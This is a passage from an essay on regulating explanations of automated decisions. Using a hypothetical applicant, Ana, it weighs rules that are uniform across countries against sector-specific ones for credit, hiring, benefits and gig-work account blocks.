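Uniform rules could also make explanations easier to compare. A regulator could count how often each lender gave a recent house move as the main reason, and investigate any lender that gave it unusually often. This comparison would work only if the rules fixed the comparison group as well as the wording. Otherwise the counts would partly reflect each lender's choice of method.

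Enforcement might improve too, since authorities could share tests and rely on one another's decisions. But identical wording would not give them equal powers. Colorado leaves enforcement to its attorney general, while borrowers can sue under US federal credit law. A uniform rule could also be weak. If every country adopted Australia's privacy-policy disclosure, the lender would need only one text, but Ana would learn nothing about her refusal.

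The best argument for sector rules is that people need different explanations for different decisions. Suppose Ana applies for a job, and software ranks her 14th out of 200 when the employer interviews only ten people. No fixed score would have got her an interview, because the score she needed depended on the other candidates. She needs to know how she compared with the people who got interviews, but the employer may have to protect their privacy. An applicant for public benefits needs a list of every condition she didn't meet. A courier whose account is blocked for alleged misconduct needs to see the evidence in time to respond to it.

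Colorado's legislators found that the content and format of notices may vary between kinds of decision, and told the attorney general to take account of practice in each sector. Schools and universities subject to federal student privacy law can use their existing procedures for notices and corrections. Górski gives a reason to respect existing practice, citing research in which tax lawyers found technical explanations completely unlike the ones they normally worked with.

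Sector rules can leave gaps, as American law did when it entitled rejected borrowers, but not most rejected job applicants, to reasons. They can also overlap. Cutter's *Explain Yourself* notes that the UK's data protection law, equality law and financial services rules may all affect an explanation, so even a company that operates only in London may have several sets of duties.

Treating uniformity across countries and uniformity across sectors as separate choices removes much of the disagreement. Fresz and colleagues cite a proposal for a global framework for explanation methods in tax law, which would be uniform across countries but limited to one sector. Credit is a good candidate for the same approach because lenders in different countries use similar data and make similar decisions. A common rule for loans could require explanations to state the recorded facts, the cutoff and the main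 reasons relative to a specified comparison group. The sentences about correcting data and getting a human review could be much the same in every sector, but requiring a cutoff would make no sense for Ana's job application.
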